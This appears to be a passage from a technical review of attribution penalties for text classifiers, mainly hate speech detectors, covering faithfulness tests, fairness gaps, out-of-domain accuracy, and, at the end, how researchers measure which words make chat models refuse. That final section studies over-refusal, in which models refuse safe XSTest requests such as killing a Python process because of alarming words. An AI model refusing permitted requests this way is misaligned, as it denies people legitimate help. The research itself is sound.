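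The experiment covers one network and one task, and the checks are themselves attributions, which could all miss the same thing. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct evidence about attention, showing that a model can give a word very little attention and still rely on it for its predictions. So although Eilertsen and colleagues brought their classifier's attention closer to HateXplain's marks, this does not establish that the classifier decides by the marked words.

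Similar doubts apply to images. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of brain tumour scans so that its heatmaps moved with the image when they flipped or cropped it. The hottest pixel then lay inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. But when they erased pixels from hottest to coldest, the predicted probability fell more slowly than before, so by this measure the heatmap had become a slightly worse guide to what the classifier needed. Adding pixels in the same order gave the opposite result, and a third test showed no difference. The changes are about as large as the variation between the five test splits, and the study used only one random seed.

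### Does it help if the marked words are enough?

Deleting words and rerunning the classifier tests reliance more directly than comparing attributions does. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, deleted everything except the marked words. The sufficiency of a rationale is

p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | marked words only)

If a review gets a probability of 0.70 for its correct label and the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" alone gets 0.90, the result is −0.20, which means the rest of the review lowered the probability of the correct label. A value of zero means the marked words alone give the same probability as the full text. A high value, despite the metric's name, means the classifier depends on the other words.

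Kamp and colleagues expected rationales that scored near or below zero to be the most useful in training, since they already contain the evidence. They fine-tuned four networks with 110 to 160 million weights each. BERT and ModernBERT are encoders, which read a text in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo are decoders, which read from left to right as chat models do. They split six datasets into 14 versions, covering sentiment, hate speech, argument detection, inference between sentences and two grammatical tasks. A second loss term pushed the last layer's attention towards the marked words.

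| Network | Type | Versions with higher average F1 | Of these, consistent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| ModernBERT | Encoder | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| Pythia | Decoder | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| GPT-Neo | Decoder | 6 of 14 | 0 |

A gain counts as consistent here if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above no change. These intervals are rough because each setting had three runs. The rationales helped consistently in 10 of 56 cases, and it is hard to predict which ones. When BERT had to detect arguments on new topics, F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, but the other three networks got worse at the same task. On HateXplain, ModernBERT improved by 22%, the most in any case, but only from 0.50 to about 0.61, which is below the 0.66 that BERT reached without rationales.

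Sufficiency did not predict these gains. Its correlation with BERT's improvement across the six datasets was −0.49, in the expected direction, but with so few points this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other networks showed weak correlations or none.

The pattern reversed for individual texts. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency values, where the classifier most needed the unmarked words, with the tenth with the lowest. In the task where rationales had helped BERT most, the regularized BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the texts with the highest values. The researchers take this to mean that sufficiency measures how the marked words interact with the words around them, and they rename it "contextual impact".

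At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The formula subtracts one probability from another, so a value can exceed 0.5 only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text. In a task with two labels, that is a correct prediction. Likewise, a value below −0.5 requires a wrong prediction. Kamp and colleagues report these same thresholds for BERT, but don't note that they follow from the definition for the classifier whose probabilities go into the formula.

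One of their secondary results tests faithfulness more directly. If training on rationales made a network rely on the marked words, those words alone should come closer to reproducing its answer after training, and sufficiency should move towards zero. For BERT and Pythia, the average moved further from zero or varied more between datasets. This does not prove that reliance stayed the same, because a few marked words on their own are ungrammatical and a classifier may respond to them strangely. But the test uses the classifier's outputs, and its result agrees with the attributions that Ferreira and colleagues had not trained on.

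### A zero gradient at every training text

A word can have a small, accurate attribution on every training text and still matter on other texts. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) made this argument against the gradient penalty, the "right reasons" term of Ross and colleagues, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. The penalty flattens the model's output at the training points but doesn't constrain it between them.

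A small invented function shows how much room that leaves. Let u be 1 if a text contains "Muslim" and 0 if it doesn't, and let the word's contribution to the score be

s(u) = 4(3u² − 2u³)

The slope is 24u(1 − u), which is zero at u = 0 and at u = 1. Every text either contains the word or doesn't, so the gradient penalty on the score is zero for all of them. Yet adding the word raises the score by 4, and the whole rise occurs at values of u between 0 and 1, which no text has. Integrated gradients would detect this rise.

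Heo and colleagues found the same thing when they trained a small network on points in a plane, with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate. The penalty made the boundary between the classes nearly vertical near each training point, but the boundary bent in the gaps between points, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but it also limits what the network can learn about everything else.

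They then proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, a type of regression in which a length scale ℓ sets how quickly the fitted curve can change. If r is the expected value of 1/ℓ², a large r means a wiggly curve. Even if the slope with respect to the forbidden input is exactly zero at every training point, shifting that input by δ changes the output by at least an amount proportional to δ × r. The only way to make this change small is to reduce r, which smooths the curve in every direction. Networks are not Gaussian processes, so the proof explains the experiment but doesn't guarantee the same result for BERT.

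Their alternative is to change the forbidden inputs during training and require the right answer anyway:

total loss = Σ_n [task loss(x_n) + α × max over ε of task loss(x_n + ε · m_n)]

Here m_n is 1 for forbidden inputs and 0 for the others, and no entry of ε may exceed κ in size. Training therefore uses the alteration of the forbidden inputs that raises the classifier's loss most. Finding the exact maximum loss is infeasible for large networks, so Heo and colleagues approximate it by taking gradient steps towards a higher loss or, in small networks, by calculating a range that is certain to contain the output. Averaging over random alterations takes less computation but worked less well.

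For this kind of training, they prove an upper limit on how far the output can move:

|change in output| ≤ 2 × C × r × δ_max × f_max

where δ_max and f_max are the largest possible shift and output. C is the greatest distance, along the forbidden input, from any possible input to one that the model already handles well. Better training on altered inputs shrinks C, so the limit can fall without making the curve smoother.

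They tested the methods on digits with a misleading half-image attached, on photographs of diseased leaves with a telltale background, and on the skin cancer images with coloured patches. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in percent, on the group of images it handled worst.

| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
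| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Worst alteration, by gradient steps | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst alteration plus gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The digits also allow a direct comparison of attribution with reliance. The median gradient size on the misleading half was 0.0023 in the network trained with the gradient penalty and 6.7, nearly 3,000 times larger, in a network trained with the calculated output ranges. Yet their worst-group accuracies were almost the same, 46.2% and 47.6%. The penalty had also shrunk the gradients on the real digit. The ratio of the gradient on the misleading half to the gradient on the real digit was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with the calculated ranges.

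Training on alterations has its own weakness when many inputs are forbidden. Heo and colleagues analyze a linear case with D forbidden inputs that all reveal the answer and one legitimate input that reveals it with some noise. After training on random alterations, the legitimate input has a weight of K/(K + D), where K is larger when the noise is smaller. With K = 10, that weight is 0.91 when there is one forbidden input and 0.10 when there are 90. This probably explains why the combination did so much better than either method alone on the digits, where half of each image is forbidden.

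A list of 25 group names is far from that extreme, but a word can't change by a small amount κ. The nearest equivalent is to train on copies with the word swapped, and in Garg and colleagues' experiments this had far less effect than penalizing the difference between the copies' scores. The task loss on an altered text pushes the classifier toward the right label, but a classifier can get both copies right and still score them very differently.

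### A swap test on held-out text

Anyone with access to the classifier's scores can run a swap test to see whether a penalty has reduced reliance on a word as much as it reduced the word's attribution. The tester takes texts that were not used in training and contain a listed word, replaces that word with another that keeps the sentence natural, and records the change in score for the classifier with and without the penalty. The tester then computes the penalized attribution on the same texts.

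The numbers below are invented to show what a failure would look like. The replacements turn the phrases into "my new neighbour", "the town council", "many families" and "a young dentist".

| Held-out text | Attribution, ordinary | Swap, ordinary | Attribution, penalized | Swap, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Muslim neighbour baked us bread | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The Muslim council meets on Tuesday | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
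| Muslim families fast during Ramadan | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| He married a Muslim dentist | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Average | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The average attribution fell by 96% and the average effect of the swap by 52%. About half of the classifier's reliance on the word remained, but the attribution doesn't reflect this. The two measures differed by an average of 0.25 per text in the ordinary classifier, where the attribution was fairly faithful, and by 1.1 in the penalized one. If the swap effect had also fallen to 0.1, the penalty would have done what its designers wanted, at least for this word and these texts.

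Replacing "Muslim" with a neutral word such as "new" also exposes a classifier that raises its score for every religious group, which replacing it with "Christian" would miss. It is also better to replace related words together. In the sentence about Ramadan, the classifier could infer the religion without "Muslim", so replacing only that word understates how much religion affects the score. The replacement must not change the correct label, which is easier to ensure for harmless sentences than for hateful ones.

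Counting changed decisions can miss a word's influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes pieces of information from a language model's input and checks whether its answer changes. It notes that this test counts information as having no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose a hateful post scores 5 with the group name and 3 without it. The decision stays the same, and the predicted probability of hate falls only from 99.3% to 95.3%, but the word still adds 2 points, which could push a milder post over the threshold.

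Two classifiers trained on the same data can also differ in which patterns they use. In the sentence pairs that Ravuru and Srivastava studied, the odds that the second sentence contradicts the first are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. But in their tests, RoBERTa, unlike BERT, did not use the patterns associated with contradiction.

Liu and Avci's penalty reduced the average attribution of "gay" to zero, and the difference in toxicity probability between "I am gay" and "I am straight" fell from 0.830 to 0.003. The attribution and word-swap results agree, but only for one pair of very short sentences.

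### What defenders of the penalty can reply

Many of the failures above involve attributions computed from part of the network or from an infinitesimal change. Occlusion instead measures how much the classifier's final score changes when a blank replaces the word, so the attribution on a training text can be low only if the score is nearly the same either way. The penalty also exposes the classifier to blanked texts during training, which partly meets the requirement that a model be trained on the alterations used to explain it.

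A classifier can satisfy an occlusion penalty and still rely on the penalized word. Suppose it learns to add 2 to the score for either "Muslim" or a blank. Blanking out "Muslim" then leaves the score unchanged, so the word's occlusion attribution is zero, but replacing it with "new" lowers the score by 2. Training could in principle teach this, because the penalty blanks out only listed words, so a blank always marks a place where a group name stood. Swapping in ordinary words would reveal the problem, while blanking the word again would still give an attribution of zero.

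A second problem is that when a post contains words that duplicate each other, such as "Muslim" and "mosque", plain occlusion detects little reliance on either. SOC handles this better because, if "mosque" lies within the window, many of the rewrites leave it out, and in those, blanking "Muslim" has its full effect on the score.

Defenders can also point to how the trained model behaves, rather than its attributions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one way to validate an attribution method is to check whether training on it steers a model away from a known misleading feature, although this does not replace tests of faithfulness. Ross and colleagues ran this kind of test with their decoy digits, and accuracy recovered on images where the grey patch was random. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026)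 report a success with bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird during training. They penalized the squared attribution of the background as the network represents it internally, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was then about as high as it could be.

For hate speech, the best result of this sort is the drop in false positives on *New York Times* texts with the stronger SOC penalty. This is a change in the classifier's decisions, so changing the attributions alone could not have produced it. However, it doesn't show that the classifier relies less on the listed words, because one that became less likely to flag newspaper prose in general would also flag fewer of these texts. Replacing the group names in the same texts and comparing the scores would separate the two explanations.

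The losses in the film review experiment may also not apply to word lists, because Ferreira and colleagues forced the attributions to match the marked words in every review, which restricts the use of all the other words. A penalty on 25 group names lets the classifier use every other word freely, and Liu and Avci's F1 did not fall. So it may be possible to make a classifier rely much less on a few words without the three-point loss that came with matching whole rationales.

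## What the penalty does to fairness, accuracy and unfamiliar text

A platform choosing a classifier cares less about its attributions than about its mistakes. Small differences add up for a platform like Meta, which processes over seven million hate speech appeals a month, according to Eilertsen and colleagues. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a broad test of how attribution penalties change these mistakes.

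The experiments used two sets of online comments, Civil Comments and one that Jigsaw released for a competition, and left out comments with slurs. They covered three kinds of bias: race (comments about black or white people), gender (women or men) and religion (Christians, Muslims or Jews). BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned to label comments as toxic or not, and three chat models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, were prompted to do the same without fine-tuning.

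### Group gaps and individual unfairness

Wang and colleagues measured unfairness in four ways. Three of them compare groups by accuracy, by false positive rate (the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags) and by false negative rate (the share of toxic comments that it misses). For each rate, the gap is

gap = Σ_g |rate_g − average rate over the groups|

With two groups, this is the difference between their rates. The counts below are invented.

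| | About black people | About white people | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 20 of 400 (5%) | 12 of 400 (3%) | 2 |
| Toxic comments missed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 |
| Comments classified correctly | 440 of 500 (88%) | 438 of 500 (87.6%) | 0.4 |

The accuracy gap is tiny because the two kinds of error cancel out. A gap can also shrink when the classifier gets worse. If training raised the share of missed toxic comments to 54% for one group and 56% for the other, the gap in that share would shrink from 10 percentage points to 2, but the classifier would miss more abuse of both groups.

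For the fourth measure, individual unfairness, Wang and colleagues replace the words for one group with words for each of the others and compare the classifier's original probability with the average over the swapped versions. Suppose the classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 77% probability of being toxic, and gives the same comment 45% when it is about Christians and 61% when it is about Jews. The swapped versions average 53%, so the individual unfairness is 24 percentage points.

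Averaging the swaps can hide large changes. If the original text scored 77% and its swapped versions scored 57% and 97%, the swaps would average 77% and the individual unfairness would be zero, even though each swap changed the probability by 20 points. Like logit pairing, the measure is also unaffected by any increase in score that all the groups share.

### Debiasing without attributions

Wang and colleagues first tried six methods that don't use attributions. Group balance trains on equal numbers of comments about each group, and group-class balance also equalizes the share of toxic comments across groups. A third method adds copies of the training comments with the groups swapped. Dropout switches off random units during training. Attention entropy is Attanasio and colleagues' penalty on narrow attention, and causal debias is meant to keep predictions stable across groups. The table shows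 BERT's results for race on Civil Comments, with accuracy in percent and the other columns in points.

| Training | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.38 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Group balance | 79.25 | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 |
| Group-class balance | 78.00 | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| Swapped copies | 76.83 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
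| Dropout | 78.53 | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 |
| Attention entropy | 79.15 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 |
| Causal debias | 78.80 | 3.90 | 7.98 | 3.83 |

Ordinary BERT flags harmless comments about black and white people almost equally often, but the rates at which it misses abusive comments about the two groups differ by ten points. The gap is also larger for false negatives than for false positives when comparing comments by gender (11.98 points against 0.03) and by religion (30.90 against 5.77). Most earlier work on group names tried to reduce false positives, but on these comments the larger inequality is in missed abuse.

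No method improved every measure. Training on swapped copies reduced individual unfairness for both networks, both datasets and all three kinds of bias. For race, however, it also nearly doubled the false negative gap and greatly widened the false positive gap. One likely reason is that comments about different groups differ in more than the group name. If abuse of one group tends to use milder words, a classifier that ignores which group a comment mentions will miss more of that abuse.

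### Results with the penalty

Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the task loss, equal to α times the average attribution of the group words. They tried several attribution methods and reduced each word's vector to one number with either the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the L2 norm (the Euclidean length). For each unfairness measure, they chose the α with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus that measure on validation data. They averaged results over three runs.

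They show most of these results only in charts. The exception is integrated gradients, which took so much computation that they used it only for race bias in BERT on Civil Comments. They report fairness as 100 minus the gap. The table converts this back to the gap, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy gap | False positive gap | False negative gap | Individual unfairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
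| Ordinary | 1.63 | 1.04 | 8.85 | 3.64 | 79.0 |
| Penalty, L1 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 2.14 | 2.98 | 78.0 to 78.6 |
| Penalty, L2 | 3.42 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 2.90 | 77.7 to 78.1 |

The penalty closed most of the false negative gap and slightly reduced individual unfairness, but it widened the other two gaps and lowered accuracy by up to 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues selected models for different measures, so the numbers in a row may not all come from the same classifier. Two values (3.34 for L1 and 3.42 for L2) each appear twice with identical accuracies, which may be a copying error.

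According to the charts, penalties with other attribution methods consistently narrowed the false negative gap for all three kinds of bias. They also narrowed the accuracy gap for gender, lowered individual unfairness for race and narrowed every group gap for religion, mostly with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues recommend attention and input × gradient with the L2 norm. Dimanov and colleagues found in 2020 that such penalties can harm both accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues attribute their more positive conclusion to choosing α by both fairness and accuracy, whereas the earlier study used accuracy alone.

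BERT treated black and white people more alike with swapped copies than with the penalty. Individual unfairness for race was 0.55 with swapped copies, compared with 1.47 for input × gradient with the L1 norm and 2.76 with the L2 norm. Combining swapped copies with the L1 penalty lowered it to 0.001. Wang and colleagues call these combinations preliminary and do not report their accuracy or group gaps. Both matter because a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would have an individual unfairness of zero.

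They also tested the effect of an incomplete word list. For gender, they penalized only a handful of pronouns (such as "he" and "her") but measured unfairness with the full list of 222 words per gender. This reduced bias slightly less than penalizing the full list, and accuracy was slightly better. The harm was much smaller than when Attanasio and colleagues left out "woman" and "women", perhaps because pronouns are common enough to stand in for most of the longer list.

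### Using attributions to find bias

Attributions might also help a moderator spot individual biased decisions. To test this, Wang and colleagues correlated the largest attribution of any group word in a comment with the comment's individual unfairness. They did this separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute correlations. The table gives some of the results for race on Civil Comments.

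| Attribution | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Input × gradient, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion probably does well on BERT because, like the swap test, it changes the word itself. Averaging the values in a gradient works badly because positive and negative values cancel. For Qwen, the chat model, even the best correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in individual unfairness, compared with 44% for BERT, so Wang and colleagues' description of these methods as "effective" is too strong for Qwen.

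Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked the ordinary and debiased versions of each network by average attribution and by individual unfairness, using the same 200 to 500 validation comments. No attribution method consistently matched the direct measurement of unfairness, which put the four Qwen3-4B prompts they compared in the right order. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how a model distributes its attributions, so the same score can mean different things in two models. Attributions also often take more computation than the swap test.

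Neither approach predicted the group gaps on the test set better than chance, possibly because the validation sets were small. If a set contained 75 toxic comments about each of two groups and the classifier missed half of them, the standard error of the false negative gap would be about 8 points, nearly as large as the gap BERT shows for race. This weakens the results for the penalty, because Wang and colleagues used validation gaps to choose α.

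After training with the penalty, some attribution methods were still useful for identifying biased decisions. Scores from occlusion and most L2 methods correlated with individual unfairness about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially when the penalty had also targeted attention, and integrated gradients got worse after training with gradient-based penalties.

They also compared attributions with language models' judgments of 4,000 race-related predictions by Qwen3-4B. Asked whether stereotypes had influenced its answer, Qwen answered yes for only 86 predictions, and those were less unfair on average than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, flagged 399. The predictions it flagged had an average individual unfairness of 4.42, against 2.35 for the others.

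Asking the models to list the five most influential words and checking those lists for group words gave 3.55 against 1.49 for Qwen and 3.33 against 1.65 for GPT-OSS. Flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradient attributions gave a much wider gap, 5.02 against 0.09. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, but a moderator without that access can swap the group names and compare the answers.

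### Reviews from other websites

A classifier trained on text from one source can learn habits that fail on text from another. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanation regularization helps with such unfamiliar text. They trained BigBird on short film reviews and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. For a second task, they trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on MNLI, a broader collection of sentence pairs.

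The experiments combined three attribution methods with six losses, all of which pull attributions towards the words people marked as important. The attribution methods were input × gradient, attention in the last layer, and UNIREX, a separately trained model that scores words. The losses included the squared and absolute differences between attributions and marks. They also included cross-entropy, which only rewards high attributions on marked words, and an order loss, which only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones. The table shows accuracy for reviews and macro F1 for MNLI, averaged over three runs.

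| Training | Short film reviews (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 46.15 |
| Input × gradient, absolute | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 52.41 |
| Input × gradient, squared | 94.29 | 90.58 | 92.17 | 90.00 | 54.23 |
| Input × gradient, order | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 55.26 |
| Attention, absolute | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 | 50.26 |
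| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.05 | 86.37 | 83.55 | 74.67 | 40.94 |

The models perform almost identically on familiar reviews, but their accuracy on long film reviews ranges from 75% to 96%. A developer who tested only on familiar text could not tell these models apart. With the same attribution, the order loss was the best of these on MNLI and the worst on reviews.

With the absolute loss and input × gradient, the gains on the three review collections are only 1.4 to 1.6 standard errors, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Joshi and colleagues published. They call the gains from this method significant, but these are too small to pass their own 5% threshold with three runs. In the later 15-run experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, the gains on unfamiliar reviews were below one point. The gains on MNLI are better supported, and the gain with the order loss is 2.8 standard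 errors.

They also used contrast sets, in which people edit a test text slightly so that its meaning changes. A model gets credit only if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly. On IMDb film reviews, the absolute loss with input × gradient raised the share of sets classified entirely correctly from 73.9% to 81.5%. For sentence pairs, the share rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

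### How many marks does training need?

Joshi and colleagues replaced the marks on individual reviews with a general list of 170,000 sentiment words and phrases, and accuracy on unfamiliar reviews stayed about the same. With the absolute loss and input × gradient, accuracy using the list was 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews. The list did worse on sentences written from templates to test specific skills, such as handling names.

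They then used marks for only some of the training reviews. Marking 5% of them, about 350, gave 92.4% on Amazon, 94.3% on Yelp and 96.5% on long film reviews, as good as marking them all. They chose these reviews because an ordinary model's highest attributions in them were low. When they picked reviews at random, marking 5% gave 92.4% on long film reviews, 15% gave 86.2% and 50% gave 89.8%. More marks should not make a model worse and then better again, so much of this variation is probably noise.

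Crowd workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a review and 110 seconds to mark the important words in an already labelled one. Joshi and colleagues conclude that half an hour of marking, enough for 16 reviews, helps on unfamiliar reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling. On the contrast sets, however, neither made much difference. The share of fully correct answers was 71.8% with no extra marking or labelling, 72.2% after half an hour of marking and 71.6% after 24 hours of labelling. Only 48 hours of labelling raised it clearly, to 77.1%.

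### When the loss made group gaps wider

In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues tried explanation regularization on hate speech, treating a list of group names as unimportant words. They trained on Stormfront and tested on Stormfront, Gab and HatEval. They measured the summed false positive gap between group names, which Dixon and colleagues introduced. Four of their five losses increased this gap on all three datasets, and on Stormfront it rose from 1.11 to between 1.39 and 2.18. The fifth, the order loss, reduced it from 1.11 to 0.56 on Stormfront, from 1.64 to 0.92 on HatEval and from 1.09 to 0.59 on Gab.

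This result differs from that of Kennedy and colleagues, who saw fewer false positives with a squared penalty on only the group names. Joshi and colleagues also marked every other word as important, so their losses pushed up the attributions of words like "the" and "on", which could easily have disturbed the classifier. The order loss is looser because it doesn't require any particular attribution for these words.

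The order loss may also have made the classifier flag fewer posts overall, which would reduce false positives for every group and so tend to shrink the gaps between them. The classifier's accuracy on Gab rose from 89.4% to 92.8%, but one that flagged nothing would reach 92% if 8% of the posts were hateful, as in the training data of Kennedy and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues do not report how many hateful posts each version missed.

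### The strength of the penalty and the luck of the run

Neither study shows what happens as the penalty grows. Joshi and colleagues fixed its weight at 1, and Wang and colleagues give results only for the α they selected. The older experiments suggest that a stronger penalty leads to more errors of one kind or another. The classifier missed more toxic comments with Garg and colleagues' strong penalty, and it raised more false alarms on Gab with Kennedy and colleagues' stronger SOC penalty.

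Whether the penalty makes a classifier flag more harmless posts or miss more hate depends partly on which words the classifier relies on instead, and partly on its threshold. A fair test of penalty strength would therefore set each classifier's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless posts, then compare how much hate they miss.

Differences between runs are often as large as the effects of the penalty. In the paper by Wang and colleagues, ordinary BERT's false negative gap for race is 10.04 in one table and 8.85 in another. For group-class balance, individual unfairness is 4.43 in one table and 3.05 when calculated from another. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) warns about the same problem in hate speech detection, where splitting the data into many subgroups makes it easy to read too much into the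 results for small ones.

The penalty can make results vary less between runs. On long film reviews, the standard deviation of Joshi and colleagues' ordinary model was 6.8 points, and the absolute loss with input × gradient reduced it to 1.3. Other versions increased it, to 10.2 with the order loss and 14.5 with UNIREX and cross-entropy. On Gab, the SOC penalty reduced the standard deviation of F1.

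The choice of attribution method matters at least as much as whether to use a penalty. Joshi and colleagues got their best results with attention for reviews and with input × gradient for sentence pairs, while UNIREX often did worse than no penalty. Wang and colleagues found that no single method was best for detecting bias, selecting models and training, and they advise choosing one for the task at hand. A method that works for training can also be of little help to people judging bias. Six annotators rated how biased 48 predictions looked from their explanations. They found input × gradient with the L2 norm the easiest to interpret, but their ratings based on it had a correlation of only 0.12 with individual unfairness, compared with 0.43 for the absolute value of occlusion.

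### Language models as moderators

Wang and colleagues penalized attributions only in BERT and RoBERTa, and changed only the prompts of their chat models. As of October 2026, no study on arXiv appears to have trained a larger language model for moderation with an attribution penalty.

Instructing Qwen3-4B not to rely on stereotypes or biases about religion cut its false positive gap between religious groups from 21.1 to 4.7 points and raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 80.5%. A similar instruction also reduced individual unfairness for all three chat models and all three kinds of bias. However, the accuracy gap for religion grew slightly, from 17.4 to 19.3 points. The chat models were also less accurate than BERT, which had trained on comments from the same source. On race, Qwen3-4B reached 70.4% with the instruction, compared with 78.4% for BERT. The larger Qwen3-8B reached 66.5%.

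The time and memory needed to compute attributions need not rule out a penalty for models of this size. Computing a gradient for one comment with Qwen3-4B took 0.24 seconds and 19.6 GB of memory, compared with 1.8 seconds and 101.7 GB for integrated gradients. Training with a gradient penalty would take more than computing the gradient alone. Wang and colleagues' occlusion penalty masks all the group words in a comment at once, so it takes only one extra pass through the model.

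Developers of safety filters have instead tackled trigger words through the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter whose designers worried that it would learn to block every prompt containing a term such as "chlorine gas" or "firearm". For each category of harmful prompts, they generated an equal number of harmless ones on the same topic, with similar alarming vocabulary but a different intent. For example, a request for instructions to make chlorine gas might be matched with a question about which cleaning products release it by accident.

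Dixon and colleagues applied this remedy to "gay" in 2018, but here the harmless text is written to match the harmful text. The remedy could also be combined with a penalty, as swapped copies were for BERT.

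## Measuring which words make a chat model refuse

Every attribution method described so far starts from a classifier's score. A chat model produces only text, so researchers have to express a refusal as a number before they can measure how much the word "kill" contributed to it.

### Turning a refusal into a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Refusals tend to open alike, so the simplest measure of refusal is the probability of a typical opening. In a test for *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building chat agents, Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, no first token averaged more than 0.26. But "I" can also open a helpful answer, such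 as "I would start with the onions".

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a longer, more specific opening. It measures the log probability that Llama-3.2-3B begins its answer with "I can't". About 88% of the model's refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts begin this way. The measure still predicts refusal only roughly, with an AUC of 0.764, which means that a random refused prompt scored higher than a random answered one about 76% of the time.

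*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight tokens that suggest a refusal, including "Sorry" and "cannot", and eight that suggest a helpful answer, including "Sure" and "Here". If R and C are the two sets and z is a token's logit, a score of this kind is

score = log Σ_{r∈R} e^{z_r} − log Σ_{c∈C} e^{z_c}

This has the same form as the hate speech score, one class's logit minus the other's. If the first term is 3 and the second is 1, the score is 2, and among the sixteen tokens the model is 88% likely to pick one from the refusal set. The score is differentiable, so a training penalty could use it. But it misses any refusal that opens with a word outside that set.

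Kim and Kim did not use a list. They measured the entropy of the probabilities for the reply's first token, which is low when the model is sure how to begin, and recorded how it changed when they removed one token from the request. The drawback is that a drop in entropy can mean the model has become surer of either refusing or answering.

They used this attribution to compare two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and sorted the words that mattered into categories by hand. In the version trained on answers that open with a stock refusal, the word that mattered was risky-looking in 61% of 79 safe XSTest prompts, meaningless in 30% and meaningful in 9%. In the version trained on answers that only explain the harm, it was meaningful in 99%. The second version also answered 71% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 39% for the first. The categories overlap, since "shoot" in "Where can I shoot a good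 photo?" is both risky-looking and meaningful.

Researchers can also ask the model the same question several times and count the refusals. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Counting captures refusals in any wording, provided that a person or a second model can recognize them. But ten answers give only a crude estimate for one prompt (the standard error is 16 percentage points if the true refusal rate is 50%), so researchers average over hundreds of prompts. A count also has no gradient, so training can't penalize it directly.

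### The attention explanation of 2024

In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) made up for the missing score by asking two open chat models of the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, to classify XSTest questions as safe or unsafe. This gave them a label they could attribute to words in the question. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, summed the results over the attention heads and took the absolute value.

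By this measure, "kill" had about as much influence on the label in "How can I kill a Python process?" as in "How can I kill a person?". Shi and colleagues concluded that the models use harmful words as a shortcut to the "unsafe" label. These words had more influence in every layer when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) stressed safety.

But equal influence is weak evidence of a shortcut. A model that understood both questions would also need the word "kill" in both, and the absolute value doesn't show whether the word pushed the model towards "safe" or "unsafe". A model may also process a question differently when asked to label it than when asked to answer it.

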